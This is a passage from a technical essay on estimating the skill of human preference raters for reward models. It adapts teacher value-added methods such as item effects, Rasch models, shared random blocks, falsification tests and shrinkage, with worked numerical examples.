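- **Adaptive sampling.** Software that looks for comparisons about which the reward model is unsure will tend to find closer calls. Someone who joins after the switch to adaptive sampling gets harder work than someone who left before it.

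Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, ask whether an accurate group of raters are experts or were "just assigned easy tasks". They examined seven crowdsourced datasets with known answers, on tasks such as spotting a kind of bird in a photo or judging whether a tweet was positive. They compared each rater's accuracy on items whose correct answer was yes with the same rater's accuracy on items whose correct answer was no. They then shuffled the correct answers among the items 999 times to see how large a gap chance would produce.

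In all seven datasets, the real gap was larger than chance could easily explain. The median rater's gap ranged from 6.5 points in a set of movie reviews to 41 points in the bird photos. A rater's accuracy therefore depends on how many of their photos contained the bird. Raters can also differ in which answer they find easier, so a control that assumes the same effect for every rater may not be enough. In most of the datasets, some items within a category were also harder than others. These were simple tasks with clear answers, and difficulty probably varies at least as much among comparisons of chatbot responses.

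### How large the bias can be

Developers can't directly measure the effect of information they didn't record. In *Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation*, Rothstein (2009) estimated how large that effect might be in schools, using reading scores for 49,453 fifth-grade pupils in North Carolina.

School principals know things about pupils, such as their grades or what is happening at home, that aren't in the test data. Rothstein assumed that a principal combines this knowledge with past test scores to predict each pupil's progress, and that classroom assignments depend partly on the prediction. Because the test scores are in the data, Rothstein could measure how unevenly the part of the prediction based on them was spread across classrooms. Rothstein then assumed that principals sort on the unrecorded part in the same way, since they use only the combined prediction. This made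 it possible to calculate how much bias would remain after controlling for test scores.

The table shows the typical size (standard deviation) of the bias under several assumptions about what principals know. The lower figure in each range applies if principals sort pupils by their predicted true progress, and the higher figure applies if they sort by the predicted change in test scores, which includes luck on the day of the test. For comparison, the estimated teacher effects had a standard deviation of about 0.10.

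| What the principal knows | Bias when controlling for last year's score | Bias when controlling for three past scores |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reading scores | 0.005 to 0.020 | 0 |
| Those scores and one equally noisy record, such as grades | 0.007 to 0.043 | 0.002 to 0.019 |
| Those scores and true past achievement | 0.010 to 0.078 | 0.004 to 0.053 |
| All of that and other facts that predict as much again | 0.056 to 0.101 | 0.051 to 0.076 |

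In the scenario with the best controls and the best-informed principals, the variance of the bias is between 26% and 58% of the variance of the estimated teacher effects. A ranking of teachers would then partly reflect differences among their pupils. But with the same controls, the bias falls to zero if principals know only the recorded scores, and test data can't show which assumption is right. Rothstein called for better evidence on how schools assign pupils, and warned that statistical adjustments for noisy estimates don't generally remove this kind of bias.

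Developers can log everything their routing software uses to assign items, which gives them an advantage over economists, who can't log what a principal knows when assigning pupils. But developers are worse off than economists if raters can choose their items, because a rater who skips an item has usually seen the whole prompt and both responses, which is more than most controls capture. Rothstein also expected sorting to get worse once rewards depended on the estimates, because teachers would lobby for promising pupils. Raters whose pay depends on their scores have a similar incentive to avoid hard items, and may be able to do so just by clicking "skip".

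### Item effects and overlap

A developer can avoid having to describe difficulty by giving every item its own number, called an item effect:

$$Y_{ri} = \alpha_r + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{ri}$$

The item effect γ_i includes everything about item i that helps or hurts all raters equally, whether or not anyone recorded it. If A and B both judge the item, subtracting one outcome from the other gives

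$$Y_{Bi} - Y_{Ai} = \alpha_B - \alpha_A + \text{noise}$$

The item effect has disappeared, so if A and B share enough items, the developer will find B's true lead of 5 points even if the router sent B most of the harder items. Mignemi and Manolopoulou (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters*, use the same basic structure for grades, treating each grade as the sum of the student's true score, the grader's systematic bias and noise. They designed their model for cases where only a few raters see each subject, because large studies usually divide the work.

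Estimating item effects requires items judged by more than one rater. If only one rater judged an item, γ_i can take whatever value makes the equation fit, and the item provides no information about the rater. A developer with a million items, each judged by one rater, can't estimate any rater effects this way.

Two raters who share no items can still be compared if a chain of raters with shared items connects them. Suppose A shares items with B, and B shares other items with C. If B is 5 points better than A and C is 2 points better than B, then C is 7 points better than A. But if D and E share items only with each other, no calculation can compare them with A. The developer could add 10 points to both of their rater effects and subtract 10 from all their item effects, and the equation would fit the data equally well. Raters who work only in Hindi can't be compared with raters who work only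 in Italian for the same reason, unless some people judge both languages. Treating a translated prompt and its translated responses as the same item as the originals would also make the two groups comparable, but only if translation doesn't change the difficulty.

Long chains of comparisons are unreliable because each link adds noise. If every direct comparison has a standard error of 4 points, a comparison through four independent links has a standard error of 8. A network in which one bilingual rater joins two large pools is connected, but if that person rated poorly for a week, the estimates for everyone in one pool would shift relative to those for everyone in the other.

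Data are easiest to analyze when they are fully crossed, meaning that every rater judges every item. All raters then face the same difficulty, so the developer can compare their averages directly. PluriHarms appears to have this form, based on its total number of ratings.

PRISM is at the opposite extreme. Zhang and colleagues list it as having one rater per prompt, since participants wrote their own. Even the 14 people who asked whether God exists could have seen replies from different models. Item effects therefore can't separate a rater's effect from an item's difficulty, and the available controls are weak. Kirk and colleagues found that features such as a reply's length, its formatting and whether it was a refusal explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Different groups of participants also chose different topics. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel,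 and people in the United States asked about abortion more than people elsewhere.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that future work could add effects for participants, models and conversations. Model effects would help, because most participants rated many of the same models. But each conversation belongs to one participant, so adding an effect for every conversation would absorb the participant effects.

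Item effects also have a weakness, because they treat an item as equally hard for everyone. A programmer might get 85% of coding items and 55% of medical items right, while a nurse does the reverse. The programmer then looks 30 points better if they share only coding items, and the nurse looks 30 points better if they share only medical items. The developer has to decide which mix of items matters before either of them has a single rater effect. Routing people to the work they are best at makes this problem common.

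### Many-facet Rasch models

Psychologists who study testing have a version of this adjustment for ratings on a scale, the many-facet Rasch model. Its main use here is to measure raters' thresholds. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied it to 50,070 social media comments. Their 11,143 raters, recruited on Mechanical Turk, answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. For each pair of neighboring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model is

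$$\log \frac{P(\text{answer } k)}{P(\text{answer } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_q - s_r - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing the more hateful of the two answers. It rises with θ_n, the hatefulness of comment n. It falls with δ_q, which is higher for questions that take a more extreme comment to get a yes, such as the one about genocide. It also falls with τ_k, the extra difficulty of reaching answer k. The remaining term, s_r, is the rater's severity.

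"Severity" is a confusing name here. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain that a rater with high severity is less likely to call a comment hateful. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses nearly the same formula for ratings of summaries, where a severe rater gives low marks for quality. In both cases, a severe rater needs more convincing before choosing a higher number.

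If the other terms add up to 0, a rater with a severity of 0 has a 50% chance of choosing the higher of two neighboring answers, and a rater with a severity of 1 has a 27% chance. If the comment is more hateful, so that the other terms add up to 2, the chances are 88% and 73%. The gap in log-odds is 1 in both cases, but the gap in percentage points shrinks. This shrinking is sensible near the ends of a scale, where raters have little room to differ, but it is an assumption of the model. Raters A and B from the earlier example differ by 5 percentage points on both easy and hard items, which is a log-odds gap of 0.75 on the easy items and 0.21 on the hard ones.

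The comment's hatefulness cancels out when two raters judge the same comments, just as an item effect does. If raters F and G answer one yes-or-no question about each comment, the model implies

$$\frac{P(F \text{ says yes},\ G \text{ says no})}{P(F \text{ says no},\ G \text{ says yes})} = e^{\,s_G - s_F}$$

Only the comments on which raters F and G disagree matter for comparing their severity. If F said yes to 73 of those and G said yes to the other 27, G's severity is about 1 higher than F's, regardless of how mild or vile the comments were.

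Kennedy and colleagues sorted comments into groups of four that covered the expected range of hatefulness, then randomly placed each group in four different batches. Every batch also included six comments from a shared reference set. The overlap linked all the raters in one network, and the grouping ensured that nobody saw only mild or only extreme comments. The reliability of the severity estimates was 94%, meaning that most of the variation between raters reflected real differences rather than noise. That figure may be somewhat too high, because someone who misreads a comment will probably give several wrong answers about it, and the model treats those answers as separate evidence.

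The model also changes what counts as good work. Kennedy and colleagues argue that two raters with different severities should give different answers to the same comment, and that each should be consistent with their own severity. A strict rater and a lenient one can both be useful, because the model corrects for the difference. But the severity estimate alone doesn't show whether a rater is skilled. Kennedy and colleagues removed raters whose answers fit the model poorly, and others who did badly on further quality checks.

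Sachdeva and Boudol used the same data to compare language models with human raters. They fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine models from their ratings of 70 reference comments. A developer could place a new human rater on an existing scale in the same way, without re-estimating everything else. However, the models' severity depended partly on which identity group a comment targeted, so a single number doesn't fully describe a model's severity. If human raters are also stricter about some groups than others, their estimated severity will depend on which comments they received.

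The overlap between raters can be small if items are assigned at random. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) considers a simpler version of the model, in which people answer randomly chosen items and the numbers of people and items are similar. The estimates approach the true values as the data grow if the chance of a given person seeing a given item is at least some constant times log(r)/r, where r is the number of people. With 1,000 people and 1,000 items, log(r)/r is about 0.007, or 7 items per person before multiplying by the constant. If people saw far fewer items than that, some would probably be disconnected from the rest. The result concerns whether estimation works at all in very large datasets, and 7 items are far too few to judge an individual rater.

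### A randomized shared block

The most dependable solution is to assign a small part of the work at random. The developer draws a sample from the ordinary stream of items and gives all of it to every rater, or gives each rater a random selection from it. Routing can continue as usual for everything else. Within the shared sample, the difficulty of raters' items differs only by chance, so the comparison doesn't depend on having the right controls. The sample also connects the network of raters and items, so the developer can estimate item effects for other items that several raters judged.

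How large the block should be depends on what the developer wants to know. If A and B both judge m items, half easy and half hard, the standard error of the gap between them is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3025}{m}}$$

The 0.3025 is the sum of the two raters' variances, each averaged over easy and hard items. With 50 shared items the standard error is 7.8 points, which is larger than B's 5-point lead. With 100 items it is 5.5 points, and with 500 it is 2.5, so the lead would be about two standard errors. Ranking good raters therefore takes many more shared items than identifying terrible ones, which a small block can do.

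Suppose each rater makes 1,000 comparisons in a 40-hour week and 5% of them are on shared items, which all raters label. Each rater then spends two hours a week on 50 shared items and labels 500 of them in ten weeks. Zhang and colleagues paid their raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At those rates, ten weeks of shared items would cost $560 to $1,800 per rater, or $56,000 to $180,000 for 100 raters. The developer would get 50,000 labels on only 500 items. If three labels per item are enough for training, 97% of the spending on shared items goes toward measuring raters.

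Kennedy and colleagues had a smaller budget but spent a larger share of it on reference comments. Six of each rater's 26 comments came from the reference set, and each rater earned $7. The reference comments thus cost about $1.62 per rater, or $18,000 of the $78,000 paid to raters.

Many developers could get most of the benefit for much less, because they already buy several labels per item. Wang and colleagues collected three to five for each comparison. If software chose those raters at random from everyone qualified, raters would have items in common through their ordinary work. Comparing a rater with three others on each item requires only about a third more shared items than comparing them with a hundred others. But the developer would need to keep every original label. Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels that agreed most, which is reasonable for training a reward model but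 would make unusual raters look more typical than they are.

Like gold items, shared items should be hard to recognize, but they should include close calls as well as clear cases. The developer should count each time a rater skips a shared item, because otherwise raters could again choose how difficult their items are. The developer should also replace the shared items regularly in case raters discuss them.

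Specialists need their own blocks of items. A shared set of everyday prompts can show whether a programmer reads carefully, but not whether they can find a subtle bug. To measure that skill, the developer has to randomly assign coding items among programmers. The developer can compare programmers with raters in another specialty only on work that both groups are qualified to do.

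## Testing whether the adjustment for difficulty worked

In the example of raters A and B, hidden differences in difficulty made the better rater look worse, and the developer couldn't have detected this from the regression's output. Economists check value-added estimates for this problem in two ways. They look for effects that can't be real, such as a teacher's effect on something that happened before the pupils joined the class. They also use the estimates to forecast what will happen when pupils get a different teacher, then compare the forecast with the result.

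### Fifth-grade teachers and fourth-grade gains

Economists call the first kind of check a falsification test. *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (Rothstein, 2008) presents an influential one, based on the fact that a fifth-grade teacher can't change how much pupils learned in fourth grade. If the pupils of some fifth-grade teachers made unusually large gains the year before, those teachers must have received different kinds of pupils.

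Rothstein used records of 60,740 pupils who were in fifth grade in North Carolina in 2000-01, in 3,040 classes at 868 schools. The simplest of three models related each pupil's gain, the change in their test score over the year, to their teacher, and compared teachers only within the same school. Rothstein first ran this model on fifth-grade gains, as a school district would, then tested it by running it again with the same fifth-grade teachers but with fourth-grade gains as the outcome.

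Even if schools assigned pupils at random, some teachers would by luck get pupils who had done well the year before. Rothstein therefore removed the variation that chance would produce:

$$\text{variance of real differences} = \text{variance of estimates} - \text{average noise variance}$$

The teacher effects on fifth-grade gains had a standard deviation of 0.15 in math and 0.11 in reading, where 1 is the standard deviation of pupils' scores. The standard deviation of the effects on fourth-grade gains should have been about zero, but it was 0.08 in both subjects.

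The false effects grew even larger when Rothstein controlled for the fourth-grade teacher, so they didn't arise just because pupils who had shared a good teacher moved up together and made their next teacher look good too. Rothstein could separate the two teachers' effects only because schools reshuffle their classes. In schools with three fifth-grade teachers, 35% of a pupil's classmates had also been in their fourth-grade class, close to the 33% that complete reshuffling would produce.

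Sorting pupils into classes by last year's gains matters because unusual gains tend to reverse. The unexplained parts of a pupil's fourth- and fifth-grade gains had a correlation of −0.38 in math and −0.37 in reading. Estimates would therefore understate the quality of a teacher whose new pupils had just had an exceptionally good year.

The second model also controlled for last year's scores, but it still clearly failed in reading. In math, the false effects remained large but were no longer statistically significant after Rothstein added the fourth-grade teachers.

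The third model allowed for sorting on a fixed trait of each pupil, such as being a fast learner. If schools sorted only on such a trait, a fifth-grade teacher who got fast learners would appear to have raised their gains in both third and fourth grade, and the false effects for the two grades would be perfectly correlated. The actual correlations were −0.04 in math and −0.06 in reading, so schools must have been sorting pupils on something that changed from year to year.

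### False alarms and missed bias

A failed Rothstein test shows that schools sorted pupils among teachers, but value-added estimates can still be accurate if the controls account for the sorting. Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, simulated schools in which they knew every teacher's true effect. They tested whether a pupil's fifth-grade teacher predicted the pupil's third-grade score after controlling for the fourth-grade score.

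They found three situations in which a good model fails the test. A school may assign pupils using third-grade scores because the fourth-grade results arrive too late. This does no harm if third-grade learning affects fifth-grade scores only through fourth-grade scores, which the model controls for. A school may also keep certain classmates together, which links this year's teacher to last year's. Even when a school assigns pupils using only fourth-grade scores, the model can fail because the test fits straight lines to relationships that are slightly curved.

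The table shows some of their results, from simulations with 800 teachers and 16,000 pupils. The last column is the correlation between true and estimated teacher effects, after correcting for noise.

| How the simulated schools assigned pupils | Test statistic (above 1.11 is a failure) | Correlation with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| By third- and fourth-grade scores | 8.34 | 0.99 |
| By fourth-grade score and fourth-grade teacher | 8.91 | 1.00 |
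| By fourth-grade score | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| By previous class, with teachers then assigned at random | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| By an unrecorded trait that affects only fifth-grade learning | 1.00 | 0.60 |

In the first four rows, the model failed the test although its estimates were nearly perfect. In the last row, it passed although its estimates were badly biased, because the trait that schools used to sort students had not affected earlier scores. Rothstein had acknowledged that the test can detect only sorting related to past records. Goldhaber and Chaplin quote Rothstein's remark that a failure is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias.

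Guarino, Reckase and colleagues (2014) argue in *Evaluating Specification Tests in the Context of Value-Added Estimation* that the estimates should be judged by how well they rank teachers. In one of their scenarios, schools grouped pupils by ability and gave the better classes to the better teachers. A model that controlled for last year's score failed a test like Rothstein's in all 100 simulations, but its ranking of teachers still correlated at 0.87 with the true ranking.

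This is less reassuring for a developer who sets pay in proportion to the estimates. If good teachers get good pupils, the bias exaggerates the gaps between teachers, which can make them easier to rank. With the same bias, the developer would overpay the best raters and underpay the worst, even if the ranking were correct.

Small samples can also cause false alarms. Guarino and colleagues report that Kinsler (2012) found that the version of the test for Rothstein's third model rejected too many sound models. They found a similar problem in a related test that compares two ways of estimating teacher effects. When pupils and teachers were both assigned at random, with 80 pupils per teacher, a test with a separate variable for every teacher raised a false alarm 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Replacing those variables with a single number, the estimated effect of a pupil's teachers,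 cut the rate to 6%.

Chance alone can produce large false effects. In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (2019), Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues applied standard value-added models to the heights of pupils in New York City. The estimated effects of teachers on height varied nearly as much as their effects on math and reading. Most of this variation was noise, because some classes happened to contain taller children, and there was little sign that schools had sorted pupils in a way that would bias the achievement estimates. The spread of false effects is therefore weak evidence of sorting unless it is corrected for noise.

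### Falsification tests for raters

There seems to be no published example of running these tests on preference raters. Developers could adapt them in at least two ways, using data that many already have.

The simpler way is to look for rater effects on a trait of the item that existed before the rater saw it:

$$T_i = a_r + bX_i + e_i$$

Here T_i is the trait, X_i are the controls from the value-added regression, and a_r is the apparent effect of rater r on the trait. If the adjustment for difficulty works, the values of a_r should differ only by chance. Prompt length is an easy trait to use. A better one is the margin between the two responses' scores from a reward model, because a small margin suggests a hard comparison. The reward model has to predate the ratings, or a rater's own labels could have influenced it. The test makes no sense when raters write their own prompts, as in PRISM,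 because they can then have a real effect on prompt length.

If the average margin is 1.5 on A's hard items and 0.7 on B's, the router has given B closer comparisons. How much this matters depends on how strongly margin is related to accuracy. If accuracy rises by 10 percentage points per unit of margin, B's accuracy on hard items will be 8 points lower than A's for this reason alone. But if the only difference is that B gets longer prompts, and long prompts are no harder than short ones, the imbalance is harmless.

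The developer can correct this bias by adding the margin to the controls. The margin can then no longer be used to test the adjustment, because controlling for it removes any differences the test could detect. A few traits are therefore worth keeping out of the controls. Chetty and colleagues did something similar with parents' tax records, which school districts don't have. They used family income, home ownership and other characteristics to predict pupils' scores, then checked whether teachers with higher value-added estimates had pupils with higher predicted scores. This relationship almost disappeared after the usual adjustment for past scores.

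Passing the test shows only that raters got items that were similar on the trait tested. If the tricky items that went to rater B have ordinary lengths and margins, the test won't detect them.

Another person's label is more likely to reveal hidden difficulty. If two people judge an item in turn, the second can't affect the first one's label, just as a fifth-grade teacher can't affect fourth-grade gains. The developer checks whether the second rater's identity predicts the first rater's accuracy, controlling for the first rater's identity and the usual traits of the item. If items have no agreed answer, the developer can test whether the second rater's identity predicts the first label itself, such as "harmful" or "safe". This shows whether some second raters receive items that look more harmful.

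Suppose other raters had judged all of A's and B's items first. Tricky items lower everyone's accuracy, and B received far more of them, so the first raters were 16 points less accurate on the hard items that later went to B than on those that went to A. On easy items, there is no gap. The average of the two gaps is 8 points, so B appears to have lowered the accuracy of earlier labels by that amount, which is impossible.

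The false effect also measures the bias. The original regression estimated that B was 3 points behind A, and subtracting the false effect of −8 gives B's true lead of 5 points (−3 − (−8) = 5). Like item effects, the subtraction works because it compares people on the same items.

The subtraction gives the wrong result if B received items because of the first label. Senior raters, for example, often get items that someone else has already got wrong. Some of those errors were chance mistakes on easy items, so the first raters' low accuracy makes the items look harder than they are, and the developer would give the senior raters too much credit. A failed test is expected here because the developer designed the routing that way. Controlling for the first label may fix the problem, but the developer then needs a different trait to check whether it did.

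The test also needs raters to work in changing combinations. If the same two people always work on items together in the same order, perhaps because they share a night shift, a low score could reflect either the first rater's work or the items they both received, and no regression can separate the two.

Chance produces larger false effects when each rater has fewer items. If first raters are right 80% of the time, chance alone produces false effects with a standard deviation of 5.7 points when each second rater has 50 items, and 1.3 points when each has 1,000. A developer who finds a standard deviation of 7 points with 50 items should subtract the variance due to chance, as Rothstein did. This leaves a standard deviation of √(7² − 5.7²), or about 4 points, that might be due to sorting.

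To test whether chance could also explain that remainder, the developer can shuffle the second raters' names among items with the same controls, recalculate the spread, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real spread is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation. Unlike the standard formulas, this test doesn't depend on each rater having many items.

If items arrive in batches, the developer has to shuffle whole batches. For example, a rater might receive 1,000 items in 20 batches of 50, with each batch on a single topic. Even if software assigns the batches at random, one rater may draw several difficult topics. A test that treats the 1,000 items as independent draws will then raise a false alarm. Goldhaber and Chaplin's simulated test did much the same when schools grouped pupils first and then assigned teachers at random.

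With hundreds of raters, a developer can use the single-number approach of Guarino and colleagues and check whether the second rater's value-added estimate predicts the first rater's accuracy on the same item. If it does, raters with high estimates are getting items that other people also find easy. The estimate has to come from other items, because an item that happens to be easy helps both raters. This version can miss sorting that hides skill, because everyone's estimates will look alike and predict nothing if the best raters get items just hard enough to cancel their advantage.

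### Forecasting the effect of staff changes

Falsification tests can reveal sorting, but they usually don't show how far the final estimates are from the truth. Chetty and colleagues measured this with a forecast coefficient:

$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\mu_j, \hat\mu_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_j)}$$

Here μ_j is teacher j's true effect, μ̂_j is the effect predicted from other years' data, and λ (lambda) is the slope of a regression of true effects on predicted ones. If λ is 1, teachers whose predicted effects differ by 10 points have true effects that differ by 10 points on average. If λ is 0.6, their true effects differ by only 6 points on average.

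Teachers' true effects can't be observed, but when classes are randomly assigned, pupils' scores can stand in for them. Kane and Staiger ran such an experiment in 2008. According to *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (Rothstein, 2017), these experiments have been too small to settle the question, because their standard errors are around 0.2 or higher. An estimate of exactly 1 for λ would still be compatible with a true value of 0.6.

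Chetty and colleagues used ordinary staff changes instead. In the large urban district they studied, 30% of teachers switched to another grade in the same school the following year, 6% moved to another school in the district, and another 6% left the district. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes, and a new teacher's predicted effect is 0.3 higher than that of the teacher who left. The average fourth-grade score should then rise by 0.1. Because the comparison covers the whole grade, it doesn't matter which pupils the principal gives to the new teacher. The predictions exclude data from both years being compared, so one lucky class can't raise both the prediction and the result.

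Across all such changes, λ was 0.974, with a standard error of 0.033. The estimates overstated real differences by less than 3%, which could easily be chance. Chetty and colleagues also reproduced the sorting on earlier gains that Rothstein had found in 2008, but it distorted their forecasts by only about 2%. Without controls for past test scores, however, the estimates overstated differences by more than 40%. Developers who have only weak measures of difficulty should expect an error closer to 40% than to 3%.

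Rothstein repeated the analysis in North Carolina and obtained a λ of 1.03, then ran a falsification test on the staff changes. A new fifth-grade teacher can't affect pupils' scores from the end of fourth grade. But when the predicted quality of a grade's teachers rose by one unit, its pupils' scores from the previous year were 0.144 higher than those of the preceding cohort. Better teachers were apparently arriving along with better-prepared pupils, who would have raised the grade's scores anyway.

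Chetty and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data but considered it an artifact. A good year for a school can raise both its pupils' earlier scores and its teachers' estimates, because the two are based partly on the same data. In *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger (2014) also found that value-added estimates gave valid forecasts, and they made the same objection to Rothstein's test.

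Rothstein replied by replacing past scores with predictions from traits such as ethnicity and eligibility for free lunches, which can't change because a school has a good year. The pattern was weaker but still there, with a slope of 0.035. Rothstein traced much of the problem to teachers with data from only one year. Chetty and colleagues had no estimates for these teachers, so their main analysis left out them and their pupils. This partly undid the benefit of comparing whole grades, because the result again depended on which pupils those teachers had.

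When Rothstein put these classes back and gave their teachers an average estimate, the slope for pupils' background fell to 0.001. The forecast coefficient fell to between 0.83 and 0.90, depending on the controls, and Rothstein's preferred figure is about 0.85. But this approach assumes that the other teachers at a school reveal nothing about the missing one. Chetty and colleagues also analyzed only the grades in which every teacher had an estimate. The result was close to their original one but imprecise, because fewer than a third of grades qualified.

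For many purposes the gap between 0.85 and 0.97 is small. On either figure, replacing teachers who have low estimates with teachers who have high ones would raise scores by most of the predicted amount. The stakes are higher for individuals, because even a λ of exactly 1 doesn't guarantee that each person's estimate is right. The same is true for raters, as in this example:

| Rater | Estimated effect | True effect |
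|---|---|---|
| P | +5 | +8 |
| Q | +5 | +2 |
| R | −5 | −2 |
| S | −5 | −8 |

The two raters with estimates of +5 have true effects that average 5, and the other two average −5, so λ is 1. But every estimate is wrong by 3 points, and P and Q look equally good although P is 6 points better. If b is the bias in a person's estimate, and estimates contain no other errors,

$$\lambda = \frac{V(\mu) + C}{V(\mu) + V(b) + 2C}$$

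where V means variance and C is the covariance between bias and true effect. In the table, V(b) is 9 and C is −9, so the bias cancels out of the formula.

Chetty and colleagues regard such perfect cancellation as an unlikely special case. Partial cancellation is more plausible. Rothstein cites an estimated correlation of −0.3 between bias and true effects among North Carolina teachers. With that correlation, a λ of 0.85 implies a bias variance of about 35% of the variance of true effects, compared with about 20% if the two are uncorrelated. Sending hard items to the best raters could easily create a negative correlation too.

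### Queue changes and randomly assigned items

Raters join and leave queues much as teachers change grades. For example, if four raters share a queue of medical items equally and a newcomer with an estimate 8 points higher replaces one of them, the queue's accuracy should rise by 2 points. A developer can make forecasts like this for many queues, using estimates from other periods, and regress the actual changes on the forecasts. If the slope is close to 1, the estimates can forecast the effect of moving raters around.

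An expert should check a random sample from the whole queue, including work by raters too new to have a quality estimate. Agreement with peers is a poor outcome measure for this test, because a newcomer's ratings also change the agreement scores of everyone who rated the same items.

The comparison also fails if the items change at the same time as the raters. A company might bring in its best raters in the same week that it starts testing a new model, whose responses are harder to tell apart. The developer can check whether the forecast is also correlated with changes in prompt length or in an older reward model's margins. If so, the slope mixes the effect of the new raters with that of the new items.

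A single staff change provides little evidence. With 500 expert checks before the change and 500 after, and accuracy around 80%, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the forecast rise of 2 points. Pooling 100 changes of this size would give λ a standard error of about 0.13, but would take 100,000 expert checks. The method is therefore practical only if the developer already checks that much work for other reasons.

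Random assignment is much easier with raters than with schoolchildren. The developer calculates each rater's value-added estimate from ordinary routed work, then gives everyone the same randomly chosen block of items. λ is the slope from a regression of accuracy in the block on the earlier estimates. If 100 raters each judge 50 items, are right about 80% of the time, and have estimates with a standard deviation of 4 points, noise in the answers gives λ a standard error of about 0.14. This is smaller than in the classroom experiments, and an expert has to settle only 50 answers. A block of 50 items is too small to rank A and B, but it can test the estimates as a group because much of the noise averages out across raters.

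A slope λ near zero means that the estimates from routed work are nearly useless for predicting how raters would do on the same items. The cause may be sorting, but noise also lowers the slope. If half the variance of the raw estimates is noise, λ will be 0.5 even if software assigned every item at random. This false alarm is most likely when each rater's original estimate came from few items. Chetty and colleagues avoided it by pulling noisy estimates toward the average before testing them, and a developer should do the same.

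Raters may also have changed since the developer made the estimates. Among elementary school math teachers, the adjusted results of two classes with the same teacher had a correlation of 0.43 when the classes were one year apart and 0.25 when they were seven years apart. Raters could change faster because they may get new instructions every few weeks. The block should therefore follow soon after the work that produced the estimates.

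Specialists again need blocks from their own field, because estimates that are accurate for code could still produce a low slope on a mix of medical and legal questions.

If the slope is close to 1, differences between estimates mostly come from the raters rather than from their items, but we still don't know why the raters differ. Raters who share the checking expert's tastes will score well on both routed and random items, so a developer who dismissed the lowest scorers could still be selecting for raters with the expert's tastes.

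## Shrinking noisy estimates toward the average

Even without assignment bias, a rater's score can be badly wrong because it rests on a limited number of items. Someone who got 62% of 50 gold items right may be poor at the job or may have been unlucky. Shrinkage deals with this by pulling each rater's score toward the pool average, and it pulls noisier scores more strongly. Statisticians call the usual method empirical Bayes because the analyst estimates from the data how much raters really differ instead of assuming it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, reports that the most successful models of individual raters use some form of shrinkage, under the name partial pooling.

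### Deriving the weight

The shrunk estimate is a weighted average of the rater's own score x and the pool's average m:

$$\hat\theta = w\,x + (1-w)\,m$$

Let V be the variance of the noise in x, and τ² (tau squared) the variance of true accuracy among raters. Averaged over the pool, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$w^2 V + (1-w)^2 \tau^2$$

The term with V is the noise that comes in with the rater's own score. The term with τ² is the error from treating the rater as more typical than they are. Raising w increases one and reduces the other, and the total is smallest when wV = (1 − w)τ², which gives

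$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

For accuracy on n gold items, the noise variance V is roughly p(1 − p)/n, where p is the pool's average accuracy. To estimate τ², the variance of true accuracy, the developer subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the observed scores, as Rothstein did with false teacher effects. Suppose every rater has judged 50 gold items, the average accuracy is 75%, and the observed scores have a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Their variance is 53.5, of which noise accounts for 37.5. The remaining 16 is the estimate of τ², which gives true accuracy a standard deviation of 4 points.

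The table shows what this means for the rater who scored 62%.

| Gold items | V | w | Shrunk estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.5 | 0.30 | 71.1% | 64.5% to 77.7% |
| 500 | 3.75 | 0.81 | 64.5% | 61.1% to 67.9% |

With 50 items, most of the 13-point gap is probably bad luck. With 500, most of it is probably real.

If every rater has 50 items, shrinkage cuts the typical error from 6.1 points to 3.3. The gains can be large in real data too. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026), a review of these methods in economics, estimated the value added by schools in Charlotte, North Carolina. Shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by an estimated 24% for elementary schools and 55% for middle schools, where a few very noisy scores had caused much of the error.

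These are averages over a whole pool, and shrinkage makes estimates worse for true outliers. Hull and Kolesár show that it increases the expected error for anyone whose true value lies more than √(2 + V/τ²) standard deviations from the average. With 50 items, that means raters with a true accuracy below about 67% or above about 83%, roughly 4% of raters if accuracy follows a bell curve. A rater with a true accuracy of 62% would get an estimate about 9 points too high on average. An excellent rater's estimate would tend to be too low.

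The method also needs a fair number of raters, because τ² is itself an estimate. With 10 raters and 50 items each, the subtraction would give a negative variance nearly three times in ten, even though the true variance is 16. The usual fix is to set a negative estimate to zero, the lowest possible variance, which gives every rater the same score. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which proposes a statistical framework for human labeling, warns of such boundary results when there are few raters, few repeats or little overlap.

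A developer who only wants to know how much raters differ should report τ. In the example with 50 items, the true standard deviation is 4 points, but the raw scores have a standard deviation of 7.3 points and the shrunk scores have one of 2.2.

### More items, same bias

Shrinkage reduces noise, but it doesn't distinguish a poor rater from a good one who was given hard items. For example, hidden difficulty in an average rater's items could lower their expected accuracy from 75% to 67%.

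| Gold items | Typical shrunk estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.6% | 66.0% to 79.2% |
| 500 | 68.5% | 65.1% to 71.9% |
| 5,000 | 67.2% | 66.0% to 68.4% |

With 50 items, shrinkage happens to reduce the error in this rater's score, because it pulls every rater's score toward the average. As the number of items grows, the estimate converges on the wrong value and the range around it narrows. By 500 items, that range excludes the rater's true accuracy.

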